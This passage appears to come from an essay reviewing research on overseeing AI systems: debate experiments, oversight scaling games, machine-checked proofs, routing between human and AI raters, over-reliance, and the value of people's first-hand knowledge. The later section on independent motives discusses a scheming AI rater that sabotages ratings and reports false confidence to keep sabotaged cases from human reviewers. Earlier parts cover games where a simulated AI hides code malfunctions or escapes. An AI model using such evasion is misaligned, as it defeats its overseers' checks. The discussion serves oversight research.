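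Ordinary arguments have a milder version of the problem. If an argument has 100 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is about 37%. A judge who checks a few steps will probably find nothing wrong and may become far too confident in the argument.

### Experiments with human judges

Early experiments with debate were encouraging. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), people debated questions about stories the judges hadn't read, and could show the judges short quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after consultancy, in which one expert argues for one answer and the judge can question them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used AI debaters in a similar set-up. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate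 and 60% with no help.

These judges mainly lacked information. They could understand a quotation once they saw it, but a judge who lacks the ability to follow the subject may not. Consultancy was also a fairly weak baseline, because the experimenters assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that beating it may show only that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

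Accuracy can also mislead, because a judge can score well by always believing a system that usually tells the truth. In a small test by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, with 100 school maths problems and an AI judge, debate gave honest arguments the largest advantage over dishonest ones. Under consultancy, the advantage was smaller than with a judge who ignored the AI altogether, apparently because back-and-forth conversation let the consultant persuade the judge.

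In the 2022 sandwiching trial by Bowman and colleagues, people working with an unreliable assistant did better than either did alone. That result now looks less promising. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on the exam questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the assistant were less likely to be right. People may simply have answered what they knew and accepted the assistant's answer otherwise. This strategy works as long as they know things the model doesn't, and it requires no skill at detecting the model's mistakes. The pattern is only weak evidence for this explanation, because harder questions may also have prompted longer conversations, and the explanation doesn't account for the results on long stories.

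Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies with questions on which people would have little such knowledge. The questions came from law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. The researchers told participants that the model was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of questions, so someone who always accepted its answer would have scored 75%.

In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after chatting with the model. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, which was still significantly below the model's own. Half of them first read arguments from the model for both answers. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the rest, and also did better than the rest on the questions the model got wrong. That last finding came from an exploratory analysis, but it is the result most favourable to debate in either study.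 Some participants caught mistakes by getting the model to contradict itself, which would be harder with a more consistent model.

In the second study, 106 freelancers read the model's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half of them received research questions that the model had written to help them check its answer. Freelancers who received these research questions scored 73%, and those who didn't scored 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested research questions were likely to help.

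Research made participants more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, although less so than when it was right. Finding support for one claim in the answer may have made them trust the conclusion, which is the confirmation bias in the paper's title. A separate group of ten people who used the web but no AI also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than any of the 106 participants who had seen the model's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58.3%. With only ten people this may mean little, but the AI's answers could have lowered good researchers' scores as well as raised weak researchers' scores.

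Recchia and colleagues tested only very simple methods and older models. They said they knew of no published test in which a method with human judges had worked better than consulting a strong modern model that chose its own answer.

### Judges who fall further behind

Accuracy at one level of ability says little about what happens as AI systems improve. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated the trend by having AI models of different strengths play four games against each other, with one side trying to defeat oversight and the other trying to maintain it. They scored the players with Elo ratings, which come from chess. An overseer rated E_G beats an opponent rated E_H with probability

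p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

An overseer rated 400 points lower should win about one game in eleven. Each model has separate ratings for attack and defence in each game. Engels and colleagues related these to the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by which answers people prefer.

They also considered a chain of oversight in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. Each shorter step is safer, but every step has to work. If each of three steps has an 80% chance of success, all three succeed only 51% of the time. They looked for the best number of steps and calculated the chance of success when the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

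| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater who is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a malfunction hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate did best because stronger debaters were barely more likely to fool the judge, while stronger judges did better. Only the first reason helps a human judge, whose ability doesn't rise with each new model. Recchia and colleagues add that the questions stayed equally hard, so the stronger judges may simply have known more of the answers. In the code game, stronger attackers did better mainly because more of their hidden malfunctions worked, and those that worked were no harder to spot. No person took part in any of these games, and nobody has measured human overseers on the same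 scale. The percentages are much more useful for comparing kinds of oversight than as forecasts.

An AI's skill at persuasion can also exceed a judge's ability to resist it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss British policy questions by text with an AI or a human persuader and measured how far their opinions moved on a scale of 0 to 100. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, AI raised more money for charity than professional canvassers did.

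Volume seems to explain much of the difference. The AI wrote about 294 words per message and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of a human debater, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Listeners barely noticed which persuaders were making things up, as the share of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with listeners' sense that their partner had lied.

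This is worrying for any method in which a person hears one AI make its case. It is weaker evidence about debate, because nobody in these conversations argued the other side, and listeners were asked to give an opinion, not to find errors. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But judges whose verdicts become training data or approve actions usually give them within minutes, before the effect could fade this much. Limiting the length and speed of AI arguments would be an easy precaution.

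### Proofs that a machine can check

In mathematics, people can sometimes leave the checking to a computer. Lean is a programming language in which someone can write definitions, a theorem and its proof precisely enough for a computer to check every step. If Lean accepts the proof, the theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions. The person or AI that wrote the proof doesn't have to be trustworthy, because they can't hide a flaw among thousands of steps.

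On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results and produced largely by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that they came from an evaluation in which the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had Lean versions.

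Reviewers have to assess the rest in the ordinary way, and some of it has already proved faulty. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. One contained a sign error that broke a central argument, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI revised another fourteen (Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026)). Consulting another AI may not help a novice either. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) asked ChatGPT about one of the high-profile results, and it replied that the result was "a serious hallucination". A novice would then have two AI systems from the same company that disagree, and no way to tell which is right.

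Even with a Lean proof, people still have to check that the formal theorem matches what they meant. Suppose a slip in a definition makes a theorem apply only to whole numbers that are both odd and divisible by four. No such numbers exist, so Lean will accept a proof that all of them are greater than a million, and also a proof that all of them are smaller. Real slips are harder to see, because a theorem can rest on many layers of definitions. Reading the statement and its definitions is usually far less work than reading the proof, but it takes someone who knows the field. For an earlier set of results, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explained that the company's staff had helped write the Lean versions and that the company took responsibility for their correctness.

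OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, shows how the formal and written versions of a proof can differ. The model worked on the solution for about 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the proof in the paper (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*), so readers who trusted the paper because of the Lean certificate were relying on a check of something other than the written proof. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs.

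Most work that people supervise has no equivalent of Lean. A programmer can state formally that a function must return a list in alphabetical order, and a machine can prove that it does. Nobody can yet state formally what would make the thirty-year water plan good. For some tasks, people can formalise part of what they want, and whoever decides which part to formalise does much of the oversight.

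A correct theorem can also be uninteresting, which Lean cannot check. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of the October manuscripts in his area. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal verification (Infobae). Others were hard to use even if true. The mathematician in Information Age describes a senior colleague who found a paper on one of his favourite problems and could not make sense of it. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve, which number in the thousands by the company's account (Infobae).

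## Combining human and AI judgements that fail on different cases

When no machine can check the work, people can still improve on a more accurate AI rater if they are right on some of the cases it gets wrong. Suppose an AI rater is right on 90 items out of 100 and a person is right on 70. If the person is right on six of the AI's ten errors, using the person's answers on those six and the AI's on the rest gives 96 correct answers. A person who is right on 90 items but makes the same ten mistakes as the AI can't improve on it.

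Human and AI judgements show complementarity when combining them is more accurate than using the better of the two alone. One way to achieve this is hybridisation, in which a rule, called a router, determines whether to use the human's answer or the AI's in each case.

### Opportunity and risk

Shi and colleagues use two quantities to describe what a router has to work with:

opportunity = P(human right, AI wrong)

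risk = P(human wrong, AI right)

An ideal router would pick the right answer whenever either source has it. If B is the share of items that both get right, the AI's accuracy is B + risk, the human accuracy is B + opportunity, and the ideal router's accuracy is B + opportunity + risk. Subtracting the accuracy of the better source leaves

gain = min(opportunity, risk).

These quantities were measured on 3,957 items. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the AI, and the human answer was the most common answer among three raters.

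| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

The AI was right on 65.3% of the items and people on 62.5%. An ideal router would therefore reach 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%.

A real router also sends people some of the items that only the AI gets right. With these figures, a router that sends people 60% of the items only they get right and 40% of the items only the AI gets right gains 7.6 − 6.2 = 1.4 points over the AI. If it sends them half of each, it loses 1.4 points.

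People were right on only 36.7% of Sonnet's errors, because items that are hard for Sonnet tend to be hard for people too. If the errors were independent, people would be right on 62.5% of them, and the opportunity would be 21.7%. But Google's Gemini 3 Flash overlapped with Sonnet even more, with a correlation in correctness of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people and Sonnet. Although Gemini was more accurate than people overall, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

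The opportunity can't exceed the AI's error rate, so it shrinks as the AI improves. The next table assumes that people stay 62.5% accurate and still correctly judge 36.7% of the items the AI gets wrong. The last column gives the risk divided by the opportunity. To break even, a router must be that many times more likely to send people an item that only they get right than one that only the AI gets right.

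| AI accuracy | Opportunity | Risk | Risk ÷ opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65.3% | 12.7% | 15.5% | 1.2 |
| 80% | 7.3% | 24.8% | 3.4 |
| 90% | 3.7% | 31.2% | 8.5 |
| 95% | 1.8% | 34.3% | 19 |
| 99% | 0.4% | 36.9% | 100 |

The judging view is roughly right about this trend. Once the AI is right 99% of the time, even an ideal router gains less than half a percentage point, and a real one must be extremely selective to gain anything. The remaining errors could still be the most serious ones, but accuracy wouldn't show this because it weights all errors equally.

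### Earlier experiments with human–AI teams

Human–AI teams have usually failed to beat the better of their two members. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. It measures differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. Teams scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of people or AI alone. Teams beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but scored 0.54 lower than the AI when the AI was better.

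Most of those AI systems were classifiers that predate current language models. Recchia and colleagues add that the meta-analysis found no overall effect among the studies from 2022–23, and that teams lost accuracy on decisions but did better at creating content. Oversight mostly involves giving verdicts, which are decisions, so it belongs with the tasks on which teams lost accuracy.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers that barely overlapped with the earlier set. Teams again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, and results varied widely between experiments. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the human researchers checked only 30 papers at each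 stage. The comparison with the better of the two is also slightly unfair to the teams, because picking the higher of two noisy scores tends to overstate how well the better one performs.

People in these experiments worked on the task with the AI, so they could adopt its mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though this is only a correlation. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the 74 studies behind the 2024 results, reports that teams did somewhat better when participants learned whether their answers had been right. AI explanations were associated with positive results when people also got this feedback, and with negative results when they didn't. People who oversee open-ended AI work rarely get such feedback quickly, if at all.

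### Sending uncertain cases to people

Hybridisation avoids some of this influence by collecting human and AI answers separately. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, the AI rater was more accurate than people overall but less accurate than people on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. Confidence was the share of the AI's valid runs that agreed with its majority verdict. When that share was 62% or lower, the researchers used the human majority verdict instead.

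People were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI on about 15% of the items, so using their judgements there raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points, to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured this gain, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences. But a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried the same approach in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, with a wider mix of questions covering specialist knowledge, facts people could look up, long texts and the detection of deception. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and at least three people also answered each one. They set their routing rules on 40% of the questions and tested them on the remaining 952. The best rule gained 0.4 percentage points, or about four more correct answers. The researchers calculated that their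 study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect this small, so the result is compatible with no gain.

The AI was wrong and people right on only 8.9% of items, and the routers kept the AI's answer on about 93–99%. Still, the errors differed in recognisable ways:

- On factual questions, people did well when one web search could supply the answer, and the AI did well when the answer required linking several facts.
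- On social media posts and conversations with a possible hidden agenda, people caught attempts to manipulate someone into giving something away, and the AI caught technical threats.
- On records of AI agents at work, people caught signs of everyday fraud, and the AI caught sabotage hidden in routine operations.

Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on tasks chosen for their relevance to safety, such as deciding whether a household robot should refuse a request or whether an AI agent's report was deceptive. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, method of adjusting that measure, and pairing of people with a model. For each combination they used the routing rule that did best on the test items, which favours the router. Even so, routing scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the people or the model alone. When they pooled all the test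 items, the best router with unassisted people beat Sonnet by about one point.

| Study | Test items | AI alone | People alone | Best routed result, unassisted people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% | 89.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | 952 | 68.9% | 49.9% | 69.3% |
| Shi and colleagues (with Sonnet) | 3,163 | 67.0% | 64.6% | 68.0% |

An ideal router would have reached 79.1% in the last of these studies, so nearly all of the possible gain was missed, even though some of the differences between people and AI were large. On household tasks with explicit instructions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe requests that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. But people also refused 15 safe requests that Sonnet correctly accepted. When judging a simulated trading agent's reports on its trades, Sonnet wrongly flagged 31 honest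 ones that people judged correctly, and caught four deceptive ones that people missed.

Shi and colleagues wrote the patterns that Xu and colleagues had found as rules, and asked a language model to read each question and use the rules to decide who should answer it. Across the eight datasets, this method scored on average 1.1 points below the AI alone, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Patterns from one set of tasks may therefore be a poor guide to another.

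### When the AI is confidently wrong

A confidence score can be perfectly calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the AI is right, and still be useless for routing. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every item. The score is the same for right and wrong answers, so it can't be used to identify the 30% that are wrong.

Researchers measure this ability with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, Sonnet's self-reported confidence scored 0.73 and Gemini's 0.68. Agreement among human raters predicted whether people were right with a score of 0.64. Xu and colleagues found that every measure they tried on GPT-5-mini scored about 0.5 on deception items.

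Suppose an AI rates 1,000 items. It has low confidence on 100 of them and gets 60 of those right. People would get 70 right, so sending these items to people gains 10 correct answers. The AI has high confidence on the other 900 and gets 45 wrong. People would correct 30 of those errors, but they would also get 200 of the remaining 855 items wrong. If the AI's confidence is the same on all 900, a router that relies on confidence cannot pick out the 30. Sending all 900 to people would lose a net 170 correct answers, so it is better to keep the AI's answers, including the errors.

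Asking the AI the same question repeatedly exposes errors that vary from run to run, but if the AI misreads the question the same way every time, its answers will all agree. On unsafe household tasks, the router rejected 39 human corrections because it kept Sonnet's answer when people and Sonnet were both unanimous.

Deception makes confident errors more likely, because a deceptive message is meant to look innocent and a rater who falls for it may not feel unsure. In one item, a user asked a chatbot which statement about eating disorders applied to their demographic. The chatbot answered "statistically less likely", which presumes that the user is male. When the user then asked about their gender, the chatbot replied that it had no information about it. All three unassisted raters judged this deceptive, in line with the reference answer. Sonnet put a 95% probability on the chatbot being truthful,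 so a router that relied on that confidence would have kept Sonnet's wrong answer.

Shi and colleagues found this problem mostly in safety and deception tasks. On three such datasets, a router based on the AI's consistency and two versions of the router that read the question all missed the same 59% or so of the available human corrections. On the other five datasets, they jointly missed only 3–4%.

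Some signals may predict a model's errors better than the consistency of its answers. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, judged records of AI agents that might be sabotaging their tasks, and gave the same answer five times out of five on 62% of items. Its consistency predicted whether it was right with an AUROC of 0.56. A separate estimator, trained to predict this from the model's reasoning and answer, scored about 0.67. That is still modest, but it suggests that some signs of error are present even when the answers agree.

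### When assistance removes the human corrections

Giving people AI assistance before they answer doesn't always make good use of both sources. In the eating-disorder example, three other raters saw candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. The candidates included the correct reading, but two of the three raters wrongly judged the chatbot truthful.

Shi and colleagues tested this kind of assistance on the whole set, with up to three candidate answers in random order. They also tested a method in which Gemini split the question into subtasks, suggested answers where it was confident, and left the rest to the person. The table shows human accuracy separately for items the model got wrong and items it got right when answering alone.

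| Assistance | Overall human accuracy | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Change where the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 62.5% to 61.7% | 36.7% to 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 62.5% to 64.5% | 36.2% to 21.8% | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but the opportunity with Sonnet fell from 12.7% to about 7%, so an ideal router could have reached only about 72% instead of 78%. Researchers use the term over-reliance for cases where people accept the AI's answer but would have done better without it.

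The size of the effect is uncertain, because the researchers have no record of assigning raters to the conditions at random. On two datasets, the models could also search the web when they answered alone but not when they assisted people. Raters also had less to do under the subtask method than its design suggests. On the cultural questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters mostly reviewed its answers.

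Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern on items where GPT-5-mini had low confidence. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised individual human accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. People gained 17.4 points where the AI was right and 5.3 where it was wrong, and only the first gain was statistically significant. So the assistance helped mainly by giving people correct answers to adopt.

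Splitting the question into subtasks failed on all 17 deception items in the low-confidence test. The sample is tiny, but the failure makes sense because people can't contribute their suspicion if no subtask covers it. In one conversation about gardening, the AI divided up the gardening advice and included no subtask on whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of assistance to find one that helped when the AI was right without hurting when it was wrong. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, individual raters without help were right 67.3% of the time. Only one form raised this significantly, to 73.3%. It showed people the AI's search results and selected quotations but withheld its reasoning and verdict.

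With this evidence, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right. Where the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict reached 84–86% accuracy where the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted people where it was wrong. Paying raters a bonus for accuracy didn't remove this over-reliance. A single round of debate avoided it but gave no overall improvement.

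Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings with the evidence-only assistance to take a majority vote. Routing reached 91.3% with these votes, compared with 89.3% with the earlier unassisted votes. Some of the difference may come from practice, because earlier participants could join again.

A third round of experiments supports that explanation. By then, individual raters working unassisted were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. Routing with their majority votes reached 90.3%, and adding the evidence-only assistance gave 90.5%, not a significant improvement. Showing people the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced individual accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Assistance that helps a beginner can therefore be useless or harmful to the same person later. The results also show that human accuracy can change, whereas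 the earlier calculation about improving AI treated it as fixed.

If human verdicts are meant to correct an AI rater, collecting them before showing the AI's verdict seems sensible. Shi and colleagues also suggest this, and recommend testing it on answers where the AI is confidently wrong. Jain and colleagues found that assistance helped on low-confidence cases, so the same assistance might not help with confident errors.

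### Lay raters, modest models and known answers

All three studies recruited raters through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and none tested specialists. On medical questions, a doctor might correct far more errors than a lay rater but might also share more of the AI's professional assumptions. We can't tell from lay raters' results which effect would be larger.

The AI models were not the strongest available either. Jain and colleagues built their rater from Gemini 1.5 Pro and used chatbot answers from late 2023 and early 2024. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash are smaller models built for speed and low cost, and Sonnet 4.6 was the mid-range model in its family. More capable models should leave a smaller opportunity on the same items, but they will also be used for harder work, where people and AI may both make more mistakes.

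The choice of items matters just as much. Shi and colleagues looked for tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, to leave room for improvement. They rejected one test of finding hidden flaws in code because the model already scored 95.8%. Their 12.7% estimate therefore applies to items selected to be difficult for AI, and the figure would probably be lower in ordinary use.

The reference answers may also be wrong. Shi and colleagues required them to be at least 90% accurate, so up to 10% of them could be wrong. When a reference answer is wrong, an AI that was right counts as wrong, and people who made the same mistake as the reference count as correcting it. Some of the measured opportunity could come from these errors.

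The measurements leave out other human contributions. The raters had no first-hand knowledge of the situations they judged, so they couldn't supply facts that the AI lacked. The accuracy scores also don't show how well people can determine what they themselves want, a question on which Jain and colleagues treat people as right by definition.

### Independent motives

The AI rater's mistakes so far have been unintentional, but Jain and colleagues also consider a rater that schemes, meaning it pursues its own aims while hiding them, and sabotages the ratings. If the rater and the system it checks are copies of one model, they may share those aims as well as their blind spots. The rater could then approve harmful work, and people couldn't detect this from its accuracy on ordinary items. A person who doesn't share those aims might still object to the work.

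Suppose an AI rater catches 90% of sabotage attempts, a person catches 40%, and either can stop the work. If their misses are independent, together they miss 0.1 × 0.6 = 6% of attempts, compared with 10% for the AI alone, so adding the person reduces misses by only 4 percentage points. But if the AI rater starts deliberately letting all of the system's sabotage through, the person still catches 40% of attempts, so adding the person reduces misses by 40 percentage points, from 100% to 60%.

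The same reasoning applies to weaknesses that training exploits by accident. If a system learns to fool a particular AI rater, its work may still fail to fool a person. Jain and colleagues suggest that a team of people and AI might therefore be harder to exploit, and that people might be harder to fool in general. These are conjectures, and people also have exploitable weaknesses.

If human review is meant to guard against a dishonest AI rater, that rater's confidence shouldn't decide which cases people see. The rater could keep sabotaged cases from people by reporting high confidence on them. Random checks avoid this problem. Suppose a person reviews a random 5% of cases and spots 40% of the sabotage among them. Each attempt has only a 2% chance of discovery, but over 100 independent attempts the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Random checks at this rate therefore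 give some protection against repeated sabotage but very little against a single catastrophic act.

People can also scheme, take bribes or give in to threats. Jain and colleagues accept this objection but reply that societies have much more experience in deciding which people to trust and in guarding against those who abuse that trust. That seems right, but existing safeguards, such as audits and rules that two people must approve a payment, were designed for human wrongdoers. They may work less well against an AI that can persuade an honest reviewer. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems were more persuasive than trained debaters.

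Honest motives also don't guarantee an independent verdict. A loyal reviewer who relies on the AI's explanation may approve the same sabotage that a disloyal reviewer would. The over-reliance results are therefore a problem for this argument too, because people lose much of their independence when they see the AI's answer first.

People may also be poor at spotting sabotage even when they judge alone, and a reviewer's good motives can only help if the reviewer notices something wrong. In the study by Xu and colleagues, which used records of AI agents that might be doing something harmful, the human majority was right 42% of the time and GPT-5-mini 58%. In the later study by Shi and colleagues, people scored about 61% on a similar set and Sonnet 69%. Both samples were small (64 and about 105 items), and lay raters are probably worse at this than people who know the systems.

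Developers might also get independent motives from another AI, such as a model from a different company or a weaker one they have good reason to trust. The higher correlation between Sonnet and Gemini suggests that a second model would add less independence than a person, but that correlation measures whether they make the same mistakes, which doesn't show whether they share aims. None of the three studies included an AI rater that was trying to mislead people, so they don't show how much independent human motives help. To measure that, researchers would need to have an AI rater deliberately cover for the system under review and see how often people catch what it lets through.

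## Facts about the situation that only people on the spot have

People who oversee an AI system as part of their job often have first-hand knowledge of what they are judging, unlike the raters in those experiments. A nurse can see that a patient has turned grey, and a technician can hear a pump grinding. Such knowledge is private information if it is relevant to the case and the AI system does not receive it as input.

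A person can therefore add something either by having a fact that the system lacks or by doing more with the facts they both have. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) discusses a model built on both differences, called information asymmetry and capability asymmetry. People who caught manipulation in messages that the AI had also read had an advantage in capability. They would have had an advantage in information if they had known that the supposed sender was in hospital that day.

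As AI systems improve, they can close a capability gap by reasoning better about their inputs, but they still need new inputs to learn facts their existing ones don't contain. For example, no amount of reasoning about a building's safety records will reveal that somebody left a gas valve open an hour ago.

### The broken leg

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retells the standard example, from a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl. An actuarial table, which predicts from past frequencies, gives a 90% chance that a Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows that will lower the estimate to almost zero, however good the table is.

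Bayes' rule shows how far a new fact should move an estimate:

odds of safety after a report = odds before × P(report | safe) / P(report | unsafe)

Suppose an AI system monitoring a building site estimates a 90% probability that the site is safe, or odds of 9 to 1. Then a worker there reports a smell of gas. If such a report is 50 times more likely at an unsafe site than at a safe one, the odds that the site is safe fall to 9 to 50, which is a probability of 9/59, or about 15%.

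The only fact about the worker that this calculation uses is how much more likely the report is when something is wrong, so it holds even if the worker is much worse than the system at judging sites overall. If a nervous worker's reports were only five times as likely at unsafe sites as at safe ones, the probability of safety would still fall to 64%, which is low enough to stop work.

The factor of 50 must take into account what the system already knows. If the system had already used an alarm triggered by the same gas to reach 9 to 1, the smell adds little new information, and applying the full factor would count the same evidence twice. A more confident system should also change its probability estimate less. At 999 to 1, the same report leaves a 95% probability that the site is safe, though a one in twenty chance of danger is still a good reason to evacuate.

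A router that chose between the system's answer and the worker's would use this information poorly, because the 15% comes from combining the two. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022) reports simulations in which a person and a machine saw partly different features of each case. The fewer features they shared, the more they gained from combining their contributions within a case.

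### Why averages can hide a real contribution

Meehl accepted that a clinician might be good at "noticing the unusual", but he still thought that researchers should judge clinicians by their average accuracy. Formulas have usually done better on that measure. In the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners 0 or 1 on each of 21 factors and added up the scores. Recht reports that predictions of parole violation based on this sum were right 51% of the time, compared with 30% and 51% for two prison psychiatrists. Predictions of no violation were right 86% of the time, compared with 85% and 80% for the psychiatrists.

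Later reviews found much the same. In 2000, Grove and colleagues compared formulas with clinicians on 136 predictions. The formulas were more accurate by at least five percentage points in 46% of them, the two were within about five points of each other in 48%, and clinicians were clearly better in fewer than 6%.

These results are weaker evidence against the value of private information than they seem. Meehl compared a clinician and a formula given the same data, which tests how well each uses that data rather than what only the clinician knows. Recht adds that the scoring nearly guarantees that the formula wins. If the future resembles the past and methods are judged only by their average performance, the best method is to group people who look alike in the data and predict what usually happens to that group.

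People can also have real private information and waste it. If the professor goes to the cinema on 90 of 100 Fridays, the table is right 90 times by always predicting that he will go. A friend who overrules it only for the broken leg is right 91 times. But if the friend also overrules it on five ordinary Fridays, because the professor seemed tired or the weather looked bad, the expected score drops to about 87, which is worse than the table alone.

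Anyone who studies how people override an algorithm has to ask separately whether the overrides improve decisions on average and whether the people have information that a better procedure could use.

### Testing whether people know something extra

In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test for the second question. They point out that an expert can add information while predicting much worse than an algorithm. For example, suppose an outcome is the sum of two numbers, X and U. The algorithm sees only X and predicts that the outcome will equal X. The expert sees both numbers but counts each only as +1 or −1, according to its sign.

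If X is 10 and U is −2, the outcome is 8. The algorithm predicts 10 and the expert predicts 0. If U had been +2, the expert would have predicted 2. So although the expert's predictions are far less accurate than the algorithm's, they show whether to adjust the algorithm's predictions up or down.

The test looks for this kind of signal in past decisions:

1. Pair up cases that are identical, or as similar as possible, in every input the algorithm receives.
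2. Count the expert's errors on these cases.
3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two predictions, then count the errors again.
4. Repeat the swapping many times and see how often the shuffled predictions do as well as the real ones.

If an expert knows nothing relevant beyond the algorithm's inputs, swapping the expert's predictions between cases with identical inputs should make no systematic difference to accuracy. If the original predictions are consistently more accurate than the swapped ones, the expert was distinguishing cases that the algorithm could not. Better use of the inputs can't explain this, so the test separates information from capability.

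Alur and colleagues applied it to 3,617 patients who came to three US hospitals with bleeding in the gut between 2014 and 2018. Physicians had to decide whether to admit each patient. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score, uses nine facts such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient later needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted sending a patient home as correct if neither happened and the patient was not readmitted within 30 days.

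| Decision rule | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with a bad outcome admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The most accurate rule beat the physicians by 24 points, but it would have sent home 27% of the patients who had a bad outcome. Physicians admitted nearly all of those patients, but also admitted many others unnecessarily. At the same level of caution, the physicians did slightly better than the score.

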